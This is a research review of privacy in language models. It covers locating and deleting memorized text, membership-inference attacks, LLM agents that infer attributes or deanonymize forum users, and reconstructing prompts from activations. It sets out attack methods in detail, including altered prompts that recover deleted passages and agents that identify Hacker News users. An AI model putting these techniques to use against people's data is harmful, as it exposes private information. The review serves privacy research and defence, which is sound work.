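Researchers have several ways to look for the parts of a model responsible for memorized text. Gradients measure how much the model's error on a text would change if a weight or an activation changed slightly. In ablation, researchers switch off a neuron, which is one entry in the MLP's intermediate vector, and check whether the model can still produce the text. They can also patch activations from one run into another, or look for sparse-autoencoder features that are active when the model handles personal data.

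*Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon et al., 2024) uses gradients to locate memorized passages in GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model. Given the first 50 tokens of each of 13,450 passages from its training data, the model produced the next 50 exactly for 442 passages, which were counted as memorized. These passages had larger gradients in the lower layers than the others did, and one attention head in layer 1 stood out.

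This head attended mostly to rare words, and its attention to a token had a correlation of −0.97 with how common the token was. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use the rare words in a passage as a signature to look up the rest. In one newsletter notice, replacing the word "email" about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt made the model get 45 fewer tokens right.

To test whether they had found the right weights, the researchers trained the model to stop reciting the passages while changing only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. This worked at least as well as changing all the weights and did less damage to other text. Changing a random 0.1% didn't work. The selected weights clearly matter, but the test is biased towards them. A large gradient means that a small change to the weight has a large effect on the training objective, so changing these weights would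 be efficient whether or not they store the passage. The researchers also tried activation patching, which pointed to other components.

Other studies disagree about the location too. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), which is about facts rather than recited text, targets the layers where the model looks a fact up. In Gemma 7B, two automated methods selected later layers, although one of them found some of the lookup layers in Gemma 2 9B. For recited text, *Guess or Recall?* (2025) contrasts the results for lower layers with a 2025 study by Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal, who reduced memorization by switching off attention in the highest layers. These results could all be right if recalling a passage takes many steps in different layers, because interrupting any step might stop the recall.

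The memorized passages also differ from the personal data people worry about. The examples from GPT-Neo are newsletter sign-ups, trademark notices and web code, and one passage in the dataset occurred 40,382 times in the training data. A private address occurs much less often, so the model may store it differently.

### Removing one address and damaging others

To test these methods against a known answer, Chang and colleagues trained only a small random set of MLP weights to memorize a new sentence, then checked whether five localization methods could find them. All five did far better than chance. The best was Hard Concrete, which learns a set of neurons to switch off together. With 0.1% of the weights trained and the method selecting 0.5% of the neurons, it found over 80% of the right ones in three of the four models. But ordinary training does not restrict a sentence to a few weights,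 as this experiment did.

They then applied the methods to text that models had memorized in ordinary training. For each text, they switched off the 0.5% of neurons that a method selected and measured how often the model still predicted the next token correctly. These are the results for Pythia 6.9B, in percentage points.

| How the neurons were chosen | Drop in accuracy on the target text | Drop on other memorized texts |
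|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming (similar to Hard Concrete) | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Strength of activation | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| At random | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The methods find neurons that matter more for the target than for other texts, but the methods that removed most of the target also did the most damage elsewhere. With Hard Concrete, switching off a fifth as many neurons reduced the damage to 3.8 points but halved the effect on the target, to 29.2.

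When an address was removed from GPT-2 XL, some of the damage was to the model's memory of other addresses. Hard Concrete may have picked some of the wrong neurons, or the model may use the same neurons for many addresses. If the neurons are shared, no localization method would make it possible to delete one person's address without affecting others. Losing a few other private addresses might be welcome, but a developer would want the model to keep public ones, such as a hospital's.

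Switching off neurons across many layers also removed the target more effectively than switching off the same number in one layer, which suggests that memorized text is spread over many layers. The exception was layer 1 of GPT-2 XL, where the edit damaged everything the model had memorized. But Chang and colleagues searched only the MLPs, so they could not have found an attention head like the one in GPT-Neo.

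### How a model rebuilds a text

Huang and colleagues suggest why memorized text is hard to isolate. They replaced activations in the prompt, one token and layer at a time, with activations from random text, then checked which of the memorized tokens changed. Many didn't change, such as a closing parenthesis that depended on the opening one rather than on the prompt that started the recitation. No single activation from the prompt contained the whole passage. The model seems to store some of the words and fill in the rest as it would in any other text.

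They also moved activations from the copy of Pythia that had memorized the passages into the copy that had never seen them. This could make the second copy produce the next one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four. When the second copy's own attention or MLP then processed the transferred activations, over half of the successful cases still worked in most layers, so recall must rely heavily on computations that both copies learned from ordinary text. For a few components in the lower layers, only about 30% still worked, and these components probably hold some of the memorized information.

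The model in this experiment had 160 million parameters, and most of the passages were at least partly predictable, whereas a phone number can't be predicted from knowledge of grammar. When Huang and colleagues shuffled the tokens of a passage, models usually memorized less of it, and what they memorized depended on more of the rare tokens in the prompt. A phone number may therefore need more dedicated storage than a paragraph of prose, which could make the number easier to remove. None of these experiments tests this directly.

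*Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* is more optimistic. It reports that developers can precisely locate memorized text in the weights and remove it, and that its own method, Balanced Subnet, does this best while preserving performance on other tasks.

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) compares Balanced Subnet with an edit based on curvature, which measures how sharply a model's error rises as its weights move away from their trained values. In sample outputs, Balanced Subnet left the model repeating the word "measure" where it had recited web boilerplate. After the curvature edit, the model wrote mostly readable text that departed from the original. Both edited models still continued a list of numbers that went up in tens, which a model can do by following the pattern. A few samples can't show how often either edit works, but they illustrate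 that a model that stops reciting a text may produce either repetitive output or mostly readable new text.

*Memorization Sinks* (2025) avoids the search for where memorized data is stored by isolating memorization during training. This could help with future models, but not with models that have already memorized personal data.

### Privacy neurons and privacy features

*DEPN* (2023) looks for "privacy neurons", which contribute strongly when a model produces a private detail, and edits them to remove the memory. According to *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), it finds these neurons by gradually raising a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value and adding up the gradients of the output probability along the way.

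A made-up example shows why the software doesn't use only the final gradient. Suppose a neuron's normal activation is 2, and the software raises it from 0 to 2 in four steps of 0.5. The gradients of the probability of the correct digit are 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the neuron's score is 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0) = 0.4. By the last step, the model is so confident that raising the activation further makes no difference. The final gradient alone would therefore suggest that the neuron contributes nothing.

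*DEPN* used the Enron emails. Chang and colleagues note that its model was a version of BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned on those emails. According to *DEPN*, editing the neurons reduced the privacy risk without making the model worse. But the effect weakened when a batch contained too many private details, a serious limitation for a company that receives thousands of deletion requests. In the test on Pythia 6.9B, the method that used the same kind of gradient score ("integrated gradients" in the table above) did the least damage to other memorized texts but left much of the target text in place.

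The location can also change when further training changes the weights. *Navigating by Old Maps* criticizes "static" localization because it can then go out of date, and reports that its own approach works better than static methods, including DEPN's.

*PrivacyScalpel* (2025) intervenes on sparse-autoencoder features instead of individual neurons. Features might be more precise targets, because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. But turning off a feature for email addresses in general could also prevent the model from repeating an address that the user has just typed and wants repeated. Turning off a feature while the model runs also leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone running an open-weight model could skip this step.

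### Why removal doesn't prove storage

Success in removing a text at some location is tempting evidence that the text was stored there. A toy model shows the problem. Suppose a model's score for the correct digit is

score = (g₁ + g₂)·s

where s = 5 is the stored information. The value g₁ is 1 when the prompt contains the woman's full name, and g₂ is 1 when it mentions her nickname and her club. Otherwise they are 0. With her full name in the prompt, the score is 5. If a researcher removes the weights that compute g₁, the score drops to 0 and the number seems to be gone. But a prompt with her nickname and club still gives a score of 5. Removing s would have worked for both prompts. A test that uses only her full name can't distinguish deleting the number from deleting one way of reaching it.

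Huang and colleagues found something like this in practice. They used three published methods to remove memorized passages from GPT-Neo 125M, then tested it with about 1,000 altered prompts per passage. Some prompts started or ended at a different point in the text, and others replaced a word with a similar one. The table shows how many of the 50 supposedly deleted tokens the model reproduced, on average.

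| Removal method | Original prompt | Prompts that start or end elsewhere | Prompts with a word replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to make the passage less likely | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| The same idea, changing only high-gradient weights | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Switching off selected neurons | 4 | 14 | 11 |

With the first two methods, the model could reproduce 22% of passages in full from the original prompt and 56% from the altered ones. This comparison is somewhat harsh because it takes the best result from many altered prompts, some of which included the first few deleted tokens, but an attacker could also try many prompts. Switching off neurons worked better against the altered prompts, although the model often produced repetitive text in response to them, so part of this success may come from damage to the model.

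Localization may not predict where an edit will work. Chang and colleagues cite a study by Hase and colleagues, which found that how well an edit works is unrelated to whether localization methods identify the edited weights as where the fact is stored.

Facts can also survive an edit that changes the model's answer. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023) tested ROME, a popular method for editing individual facts in a model's weights. The paper counts a fact as incompletely deleted if an attacker can produce a short list of candidates that includes it. With lists of 20, attackers who could see inside the model recovered the deleted fact 38% of the time, and those who saw only its outputs did so 29% of the time. The harm depends on the kind of fact, since someone with 20 possible phone numbers can call them all, but 20 possible diagnoses reveal much less.

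A model's intermediate layers can still contain a fact that its final layers no longer express, as with a user's gender in LLaMa2Chat. This gives an attacker with white-box access an advantage. Checking an edit only by the model's replies can miss the remaining fact.

One defence in the same study cut the white-box attacks' success from 38% to 2.4% without further damage to the model's knowledge. It also helped against some attacks it wasn't designed for. Another defence, which used training on additional examples to stop attackers who see only the outputs, didn't work. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* warns that defences may always lag behind new attacks. For an open-weight model, even a perfect edit would protect only the new version, because people who had already downloaded the old weights would still have the phone number.

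## Detecting from activations whether a text was in the training data

A model may respond slightly differently to a text it was trained on, even if it can't reproduce that text. Membership inference uses such differences to test whether a given text was in the training data (a member) or not (a non-member). The person running the test already has the text and learns only whether it is a member.

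The fact that a text was in a model's training data can itself be private. Suppose an addiction clinic fine-tunes a model on its patients' records, and an employer has a letter in which a doctor describes a woman's general health. The letter doesn't mention addiction, but if the employer can show that it was in the training data, he learns that she was probably a patient there. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) traces the idea to genetics, where Homer and colleagues showed that published statistics could reveal whether a particular person's genome was in the database behind them. Patients and writers could also use such a test to check whether a company trained on their text without permission.

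The simplest tests use the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts a text's tokens on average. A low loss suggests that the text was in the training data, but a common sentence also has a low loss even if it wasn't. Some methods therefore look only at the least likely tokens, and others compare the loss with a second model's. All of these methods need the token probabilities but not the activations.

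### Scoring a membership test

AUC here is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Very different tests can have the same AUC. Suppose test A identifies 20% of members with certainty and scores all other texts at random. Its AUC is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Test B also has an AUC of 0.6, but it scores members only slightly higher than non-members on average, and the two groups' scores follow bell curves that mostly overlap.

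Researchers compare the tests by setting each one's threshold so that it flags a fixed share of non-members, the false-positive rate. The share of members it then flags is the true-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 5%, test A flags 24% of members and test B about 10%.

A membership test with a good true-positive rate can still be wrong about most of the texts it flags if few of the texts tested are members. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) reports an average true-positive rate of 42% at a false-positive rate of 5% on three commercial models. If 100 of 10,000 texts were members, a test with these rates would flag 42 members and 495 non-members, so only 8% of its flags would be right. On a benchmark with equal numbers of members and non-members, 89% would be right. For half of the flags to be right among the 10,000 texts,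 the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.4% with the true-positive rate unchanged.

### Probes on activations and attention

In *LUMIA*, Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2024) averaged each layer's activations over all the tokens of a text and trained a separate probe on each layer to distinguish members of the training data from non-members. They call the probes linear, but the probes are small multilayer perceptrons, which can also detect nonlinear patterns. They used Pythia and GPT-Neo models, whose training data is known. For most benchmarks, they used 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, with 80% used to train the probes and the rest to test them.

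LUMIA's AUC was on average about 16% higher than that of earlier methods in relative terms (as in a rise from 0.50 to 0.58). Its AUC exceeded 0.6, the paper's threshold for success, in 65% of cases, compared with 45% for the earlier methods.

*AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) used attention patterns instead. For each token, an attention head assigns weights to the tokens it can draw on, and these weights add up to 1. Zaree and colleagues expected the weights to be more concentrated for texts in the training data, and to change more consistently from layer to layer.

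One of the measures is the centre of a token's attention. If the weights on the first three tokens are (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the centre is 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.7. If the weights in the next layer are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the centre is 1.6, a shift of 1.1. Other measures compare the whole attention pattern between layers, or before and after an edit to the text, such as deleting a few tokens. A small neural network then learns to classify texts from these measurements.

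The paper gives conflicting reasons for using the edits. In one place it says members' attention should change more than non-members' when the text changes, and in another place less. The classifier can learn whichever pattern occurs, so its success doesn't confirm either explanation.

On 32-token passages from WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, the version of AttenMIA that compares layers had an average AUC of 0.990 across five models. It detected 87% of training passages at a false-positive rate of 1%. The best method that used only probabilities, ReCaLL, had an AUC of 0.901 and detected 17.5%.

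Wu and Cao consider white-box attacks impractical, but they define white-box access to include the whole training set, which would leave nothing to infer. People who download an open-weight model often get the weights without the data, so the attack makes sense for them. They would still need examples to train the classifier. To use LUMIA or AttenMIA on the clinic's model, the employer would need other texts that he already knew were in the training set or outside it.

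### Benchmarks that can be passed without the model

The members in WikiMIA come from before a cut-off date and the non-members from after it, so a classifier can learn to label a passage about a recent event as a non-member without using a language model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr demonstrated this problem in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), and Meeus and colleagues also built classifiers that used only features of the documents. Garg raised a similar objection to the role-played conversations.

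Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues list the scores of these classifiers next to their own. This table shows the better text-only score for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | AUC of a classifier that never sees the model | AUC of LUMIA |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 0.987 | 0.99 |
| Gutenberg books | 0.964 | 0.98 |
| Wikipedia, split by date | 0.799 | 0.93 |
| arXiv papers, split by date | 0.756 | 0.86 |
| arXiv papers, one-month split | 0.684 | 0.93 |

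On the first two benchmarks, LUMIA's result is almost no evidence of memorization, because one can tell from the text alone whether it was in the training data. The same applies to AttenMIA's 0.990 on WikiMIA.

LUMIA does much better than the text-only classifiers on the other three, but this doesn't show that it detects membership either. A language model's activations contain a lot of information about a text, including its subject and style, so a probe on them could recognize newer papers better than a simple classifier does. A good control would be to run the same probe on the activations of a model that had trained on neither group. If it scored just as well, the probe would be detecting when the papers were written rather than whether the model had trained on them.

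An earlier result supports this suspicion. Liu and colleagues also probed activations, but they fine-tuned their models on known texts to ensure that the models had seen the members. Their AUC on WikiMIA was 0.698, far below LUMIA's 0.99. Probes trained this way may have less chance to learn the difference in dates, though other differences between the methods could also explain the gap.

### When members and non-members are alike

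Duan and colleagues (2024) built a better benchmark, MIMIR, from the Pile, the public dataset used to train Pythia. MIMIR has several versions, which differ in how many word sequences the non-members share with the training data. The version with the most overlap is the closest to a random split, because its non-members are the most like the members. In the version with the least overlap, the non-members are unusual texts, and a classifier can learn what makes them unusual.

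These are the AUCs for a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. The column for earlier methods gives the best AUC from four methods that use the model's probabilities, including one that compares them with a second model's.

| Source of the texts | Best earlier method, high overlap | LUMIA, high overlap | LUMIA, low overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| GitHub | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
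| PubMed | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Web pages | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| arXiv | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Maths problems | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Hacker News | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

LUMIA's near-perfect score on PubMed drops to 0.58 when the non-members resemble the members, and most of its advantage over the probability methods disappears. GitHub is the main exception, although the earlier methods also do better there. Even the high-overlap version isn't a true random split.

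The small remaining gains are hard to interpret because Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues report only the best layer, which they seem to have chosen using the same texts they used to compute the score. With 400 test texts, the AUC of a useless probe would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.03. Averaging over three runs, as they did, reduces this variation, but picking the best of dozens of layers raises the score. Activations probably carry a weak sign of membership here.

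AttenMIA's results on MIMIR look much stronger, with an average AUC of 0.87 on Pythia 6.9B. However, the simplest probability method in that study scored 0.86 on maths problems, while a loss-based test scored 0.49 on the high-overlap texts above. Zaree and colleagues therefore seem to have used an easier version of MIMIR with less overlap. Their reported results don't show how AttenMIA performs on randomly split data.

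They also tested Pythia models trained on data without duplicates, which should reduce memorization. AttenMIA's AUC changed by at most about 0.02, and they concluded that removing duplicates is not enough to protect privacy. But a classifier that relied on differences between the texts that were in the training data and those that weren't would give the same result, since removing duplicates doesn't change the test texts.

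LUMIA's experiments with models that process images have a similar weakness. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues used the official training sets of public datasets as members and the official test sets as non-members. The AUC reached 0.99 on ScienceQA, a set of science questions with images. They found that the images in the two groups were similar on average, but this doesn't rule out differences in the wording of the questions.

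### What a much stronger attack achieves

The weak results on MIMIR might mean that the attacks were poor or that models retain little sign of most training texts. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested these explanations in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* using LiRA, one of the strongest known attacks. LiRA requires researchers to train many reference models in the same way as the target.

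They took a pool of web pages and trained each reference model on a random half, so about half the models had trained on any given page. For each page, they could compare the target model's loss with the losses of reference models that had trained on it and those that hadn't. Suppose the first group's losses average 2.0 and the second group's average 2.2, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the losses in each group are normally distributed and the target's loss is 1.9, that loss is about 2.7 times as likely for a model that trained on the page as for one that didn't. A commonplace page isn't mistaken for training data just because its loss is low, since its loss is low in both groups.

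Hayes and colleagues trained over 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Because they chose the training pages at random, the membership inference attack couldn't succeed by recognizing dates or topics. With 128 reference models per attack, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 on models trained in the usual way, with one pass over an amount of data suited to their size. Larger models weren't consistently easier to attack, and the AUC was only 0.553 on the billion-parameter model.

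The attack did better when the model had seen each text more than once. For one 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. Longer texts and texts that came later in training were also easier to detect. In AttenMIA's tests on WikiMIA, however, shorter passages were easier to classify, which is another reason to doubt that AttenMIA's scores there come mainly from memorization.

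LiRA's classifications of individual texts were often unreliable. In a pool that was half training members, 287 of the 1,000 pages it scored as most likely to be members were not. If only 1% of the pool were members, roughly 2% of pages scored this highly would be members. For many texts, changing the order of the training data could also change the classification.

These models are small by current standards, and nobody could afford to train 128 copies of a leading commercial model for a test like this. Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what weaker, more practical attacks can achieve in this setting. That bound is reasonable for attacks that use the loss, but LiRA doesn't use activations, so an attack that combined activations with reference models might do better.

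### Recognizing recited text

A model may also be very unlikely to reproduce a text even when an attack can detect that the text was in its training data. Hayes and colleagues checked whether the attacked model would reproduce any of the 713 pages that LiRA had correctly and most confidently identified as members. Even for the page it was most likely to reproduce, prompting it with the first 50 tokens would take about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of generating the next 50.

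A developer may care more about detecting when the model is reciting a training text, so that the system can stop it. Zaree and colleagues tested whether AttenMIA could identify recited text after GPT-2 had written it. They gave GPT-2 the first 5 to 10 tokens of 14,000 web texts and had it write 256 more. Among the 1,000 outputs closest to the real continuations and the 1,000 least close, AttenMIA's scores had a correlation of 0.48 with how closely the output matched. The best method based on probabilities and compressibility reached 0.32.

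Using only the best and worst matches probably makes these correlations higher than they would be on all the outputs. A close match also doesn't prove memorization. In one example, GPT-2 continued an alphabetical list of countries, which it could have learned from any of thousands of pages.

A model computes its attention as it writes, so a provider could in principle run a classifier like this during generation and stop the reply before it included a phone number. Zaree and colleagues scored only finished text, so their experiment doesn't show how early the classifier would give a warning or how often it would interrupt harmless replies.

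### Whether the internals are needed

The test from the base-rate example works without any access to the model's internals. Niu and colleagues repeatedly ask the model for the next word and count how often it gives the one in the text, with partial credit for similar words. Doing this for every word gives an estimate of the text's average log-probability, LL. They repeat the process with a few known members placed before the text, and again with a few known non-members. The score is

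(LL after non-members − LL after members) / LL alone

If the three values are −2.6, −2.1 and −2.0, the score is −0.5 / −2.0 = 0.25. A higher score suggests a member.

On WikiMIA-25, a newer benchmark, the AUC was 0.66 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.78 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.91 for GPT-5-Chat. Each of these commercial models from 2025 was tested on about 240 short texts.

On the original WikiMIA, with 32-token passages and Pythia 6.9B, the AUC was 0.85 for Niu and colleagues' method, 0.92 for ReCaLL, which uses probabilities, and 0.99 for AttenMIA. More access to the model seems to help, but the classifier with no access to the model also scored 0.99, so the ranking may reflect only how well each method picks up differences in the text.

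Niu and colleagues' method depends heavily on the example texts placed before the passage being tested. Its AUC on these passages was 0.59 without examples, and 0.57 with correctly labelled members and non-members from GitHub instead of WikiMIA. Niu and colleagues conclude that the examples need to come from a similar domain. Another possible explanation is that the model learns from WikiMIA's examples what older and newer articles look like, which would help the method even if the model had memorized nothing.

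On current evidence, white-box access has a clear advantage mainly on benchmarks where the text alone is enough to tell whether it was in the training data. On the high-overlap texts in MIMIR, the fairest comparison available, white-box access adds a few hundredths to the AUC for most sources.

### Fine-tuned models

Training texts are easier to detect in a model fine-tuned on clinic records than in one trained once on web data. Hayes and colleagues' results suggest that membership is easier to detect when a model sees a text repeatedly or late in training, and both are typical of fine-tuning.

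Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pop Quiz Attack*, fine-tuned six models, including GPT-4o, on half of the texts in each of several datasets and kept the other half as non-members. GPT-4 wrote four multiple-choice questions about each text, for example about a television series' viewer rating, and the researchers counted how many the fine-tuned model got right. The average AUC was 0.873, compared with 0.667 for three earlier attacks on four of the models. On synthetic medical records it was 0.815. That figure excludes GPT-4o because OpenAI doesn't allow fine-tuning on such sensitive data.

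The quiz uses only the model's answers, yet its AUC is well above LUMIA's on most high-overlap texts and LiRA's after one pass. The models and data differ, but the comparison suggests that how a model was trained can matter more than whether an attacker can read its activations. AttenMIA's main tests used models as released, so they don't show how much attention patterns would add after fine-tuning. A developer could find out by fine-tuning a model on a random half of a set of records and running both kinds of attack.

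The quiz tests whether the model can answer questions about the facts in a text, so it can't distinguish the woman's letter from another document with the same details. Its standard rule counts a text as a member if the model answers at least two of the four questions correctly. Each question has four options, so random guesses would pass 26% of the time. In the pool of 10,000 texts with 100 members, that would produce about 2,600 false flags, so fewer than 4% of the flags would be correct even if the quiz flagged every member. Requiring four correct answers would reduce the false flags from guessing to about 39, but it would also miss some members. A model can also often do better than chance on questions about an ordinary medical history, even if the text wasn't in its training data.

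## Whether activations reveal more than the text does

The quiz attack used only a model's answers, and one can argue more generally that reading activations adds no privacy risk for users. A model computes its activations from its weights and the text it receives, and no computation can add information about the person who wrote the text. Whoever has the activations usually also has the text. If both points are right, a readout can't expose anything the conversation hadn't already exposed.

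The first point rests on the data-processing inequality. Let A be an attribute of the user, X the text, W the weights and H the activations. Then

I(A; H) ≤ I(A; X, W)

where I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose half of a model's users are women, so a user's gender starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. If an ideal reader with the text and the weights ends up 80% sure of each user's gender, 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain, so the text and weights have supplied 0.28. No probe or decoder can get more than 0.28 bits out of the activations. Garg, whose ceiling on probe scores uses the same inequality, credits Pimentel and colleagues (2020) with applying it to probes.

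The inequality is guaranteed only if X includes everything the model received, such as the system prompt, stored memories and earlier messages. The activations on a user's last message could reveal more than the message itself, because they also contain information from the rest of that input.

### What language models already infer from text

The best support for the argument is how much a language model can infer about people without anyone reading its activations. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration. In one of its examples, someone complains online about always getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a hook turn. GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

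Staab and colleagues collected 520 Reddit profiles with comments from 2012 to 2016 and hand-labelled up to eight attributes for each, including location, income and relationship status. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three did 95.2% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. The researchers estimated that GPT-4 cost about a hundredth as much as human labellers and took 1/240 of the time.

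The researchers inferred the labels from the comments themselves, and they chose forums where people tend to reveal personal details. The scores therefore show that GPT-4 could replace a human profiler on such material, but they don't measure how often either was right about the person.

GPT-4 still inferred the user's location correctly about 55% of the time, down from 86%, after a commercial tool had deleted places, ages, organizations and similar details from the text. Across all the attributes the tool covered, accuracy fell from 85% to 44% where the user had more or less stated the answer, but only from 78% to 64% where a human labeller had needed to infer it. A tool that looks for place names would miss indirect clues to location such as "hook turn".

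The models in that study are long out of date, and newer ones can identify people by name as well as infer their attributes. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each profile to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and made no guess about most of the others. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification.

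A second test worked in the other direction, searching about 89,000 Hacker News users for the accounts that matched 987 LinkedIn profiles. At a setting where 99% of its guesses were right, the language-model method found 45% of the accounts. An older method, which matches people on listed attributes such as employers and cities, found 0.1%.

These people had linked their accounts publicly, so they probably took less care to stay anonymous than most users of pseudonyms. Lermen and colleagues accept that this may inflate the share of people they identified, but argue that the agent shouldn't make more wrong guesses when users are more careful. Even if they are right, each guess would be less reliable. For example, if the agent had named only 34 of the 338 people correctly and made the same 25 mistakes, 58% of its guesses would have been right instead of 90%.

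The agent also tried to identify scientists who really were anonymous, using interviews that Anthropic had published with some details removed. It named 9 of 33, apparently correctly, though nobody could fully verify the matches.

Both studies used only text and models that anyone could query. Zaman and Garimella's work on ChatGPT histories, described earlier, suggests that private conversations are revealing too. A company that has a user's messages can therefore learn a lot about that user without a probe.

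### The cost of a reading

The data-processing inequality limits what a reader with unlimited time and computing power could learn, but real readers have limited amounts of both. Anyone who knows the number 8,633 has enough information, in principle, to work out its two prime factors, 89 and 97. Being told the factors saves work, though, and if the number has hundreds of digits, nobody may be able to find them otherwise.

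Activations can save work in the same way. By the middle layers, a model may already have connected "hook turn" with Melbourne, and a weighted sum of the activations can then pick up a result that no weighted sum of the original words would give. Garg's review of earlier work mentions V-information (Xu and colleagues, 2020), which measures only the information that a restricted set of predictors can use. Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase as the data is processed.

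A probe can save a provider a lot of computation, because the provider has to compute the activations anyway. A linear probe on LLaMa2Chat-13B takes about 10,000 operations, two for each of its 5,120 input activations. A separate language model with 8 billion weights takes roughly two operations per weight for every token, or 8 trillion for a 500-token conversation. By this count, the separate model takes about 800 million times as many operations as the probe.

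That figure overstates the probe's advantage for two reasons. First, TalkTuner's most accurate probes need the model to process the appended sentence for each attribute. This takes about 200 billion operations, or about one-fortieth of what the second model needs. The probes fitted to the user's own message avoid this step. Second, word counts, which need no language model, did about as well as the probes on TalkTuner's test conversations. Probes would have an advantage on clues like the hook turn, which word counts can use only if the phrase appeared often enough in their training examples.

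A company also has to collect labelled conversations before it can train a probe, whereas it can just ask a language model to read the text. A probe makes more sense for a company that wants to check every message for the same few things. The interpretability company Goodfire and the Japanese internet company Rakuten have built activation probes that detect personal data in messages. Detecting a phone number so that software can remove it protects users, but a company would save just as much by using probes to profile them.

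Cost is a serious objection to dismissing probes because a language model could have read the same text. The case against text inference also rests on cost. Lermen and colleagues point out that their models use clues a skilled investigator would also notice, but that doing so now costs less. Anyone who considers text inference a new danger because it is now cheap, even though people could always do it slowly, can't consistently ignore cost when judging probes.

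### Facts and answers that the text doesn't contain

Activations can contain information that the text alone does not, because the model also draws on its weights. Suppose a stranger types only the name of the woman whose phone number the model memorized. The name gives no information about the last seven digits, which amount to about 23 bits. But the model can bring them from its weights into its activations, like the biographical facts that Karvonen and colleagues' decoder recovered. This doesn't violate the inequality, because the weights are on its right-hand side.

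Writing style may work similarly, if a model has seen enough of someone's work to recognize it. The *'truesight (stylometry)' directory* (2023), a regularly updated bibliography on the writer Gwern's website, lists several accounts from 2026 of Claude Opus 4.7 identifying authors. According to the title of another account, by a writer called Piper, the model needs 150 words of text. These are anecdotes, and probably come mostly from people who publish a lot, so they are weak evidence about ordinary users. They also describe models' replies, which anyone with a chat account can see.

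Memorized facts could also contribute to Lermen and colleagues' results, since the models had probably trained on posts from Hacker News and Reddit. The researchers doubt that memorization explains the results, partly because the models did considerably better with more time to reason.

Activations matter more when the model has a fact but won't state it. LLaMa2Chat usually declined to name the user's gender, and Choi and colleagues' decoder did better on gender than asking the model. But refusals do little to protect someone whose text an attacker already has, because the attacker can try another model. In Staab and colleagues' tests, the refusal rate ranged from zero to 10.7%, depending on the provider, and another safety filter may have caused many of the refusals at the provider with the highest rate. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about preventing deanonymization with refusals,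 because much of what the model is asked to do looks like ordinary summarizing and searching.

Switching to another model doesn't help with two kinds of information. One is a memorized fact, such as the phone number, which may not be in other models' training data. The other is what this model assumes about the user. Two models can infer different genders from the nurse's message, so the message alone doesn't show which assumption shaped the advice.

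### Recovering the text from activations

Some parties have the activations but not the text. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) names two: the host in split inference, which receives activations from the user's machine, and an outside auditor whom a provider lets read activations to check for safety problems. Developers had often assumed that activations from deep layers were too abstract to turn back into words.

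Dong and colleagues first assumed that the host or auditor also had the model's weights. From the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, they reconstructed a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens with an F1 score of 86.88 out of 100 for matching tokens. With the best settings, the score averaged about 97 for the longest prompts in two health datasets. All of these reconstructions still contained stray wrong words. But with Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model, they recovered up to 64% of the long prompts in one dataset exactly.

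Reconstruction is harder without the model's weights. Dong and colleagues then tested an attacker who could only collect activations for their own texts and train a second model to translate activations into words. With Llama 3.3 70B, this attack reached an F1 of 91 on mental-health messages but only 60 on programming questions, which were less like the training texts. When the researchers substituted a related model for the missing weights, F1 never exceeded about 43.

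Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost never produce the same activations at the last token of a standard transformer, the architecture behind these language models. This explains why a prompt can be reconstructed from its activations.

Suppose a toy model has a single weight w, and one prompt produces the activation w while another produces w². The two activations are equal only if w is exactly 0 or 1, and a weight drawn at random from a continuous range has no chance of being either. In a real model, the difference between two prompts' activations is also a smooth function of the weights, of a kind that is zero either everywhere or only at exceptional values. Nikolaou and colleagues show that the difference isn't zero everywhere, and that ordinary training doesn't move the weights onto the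 exceptional values.

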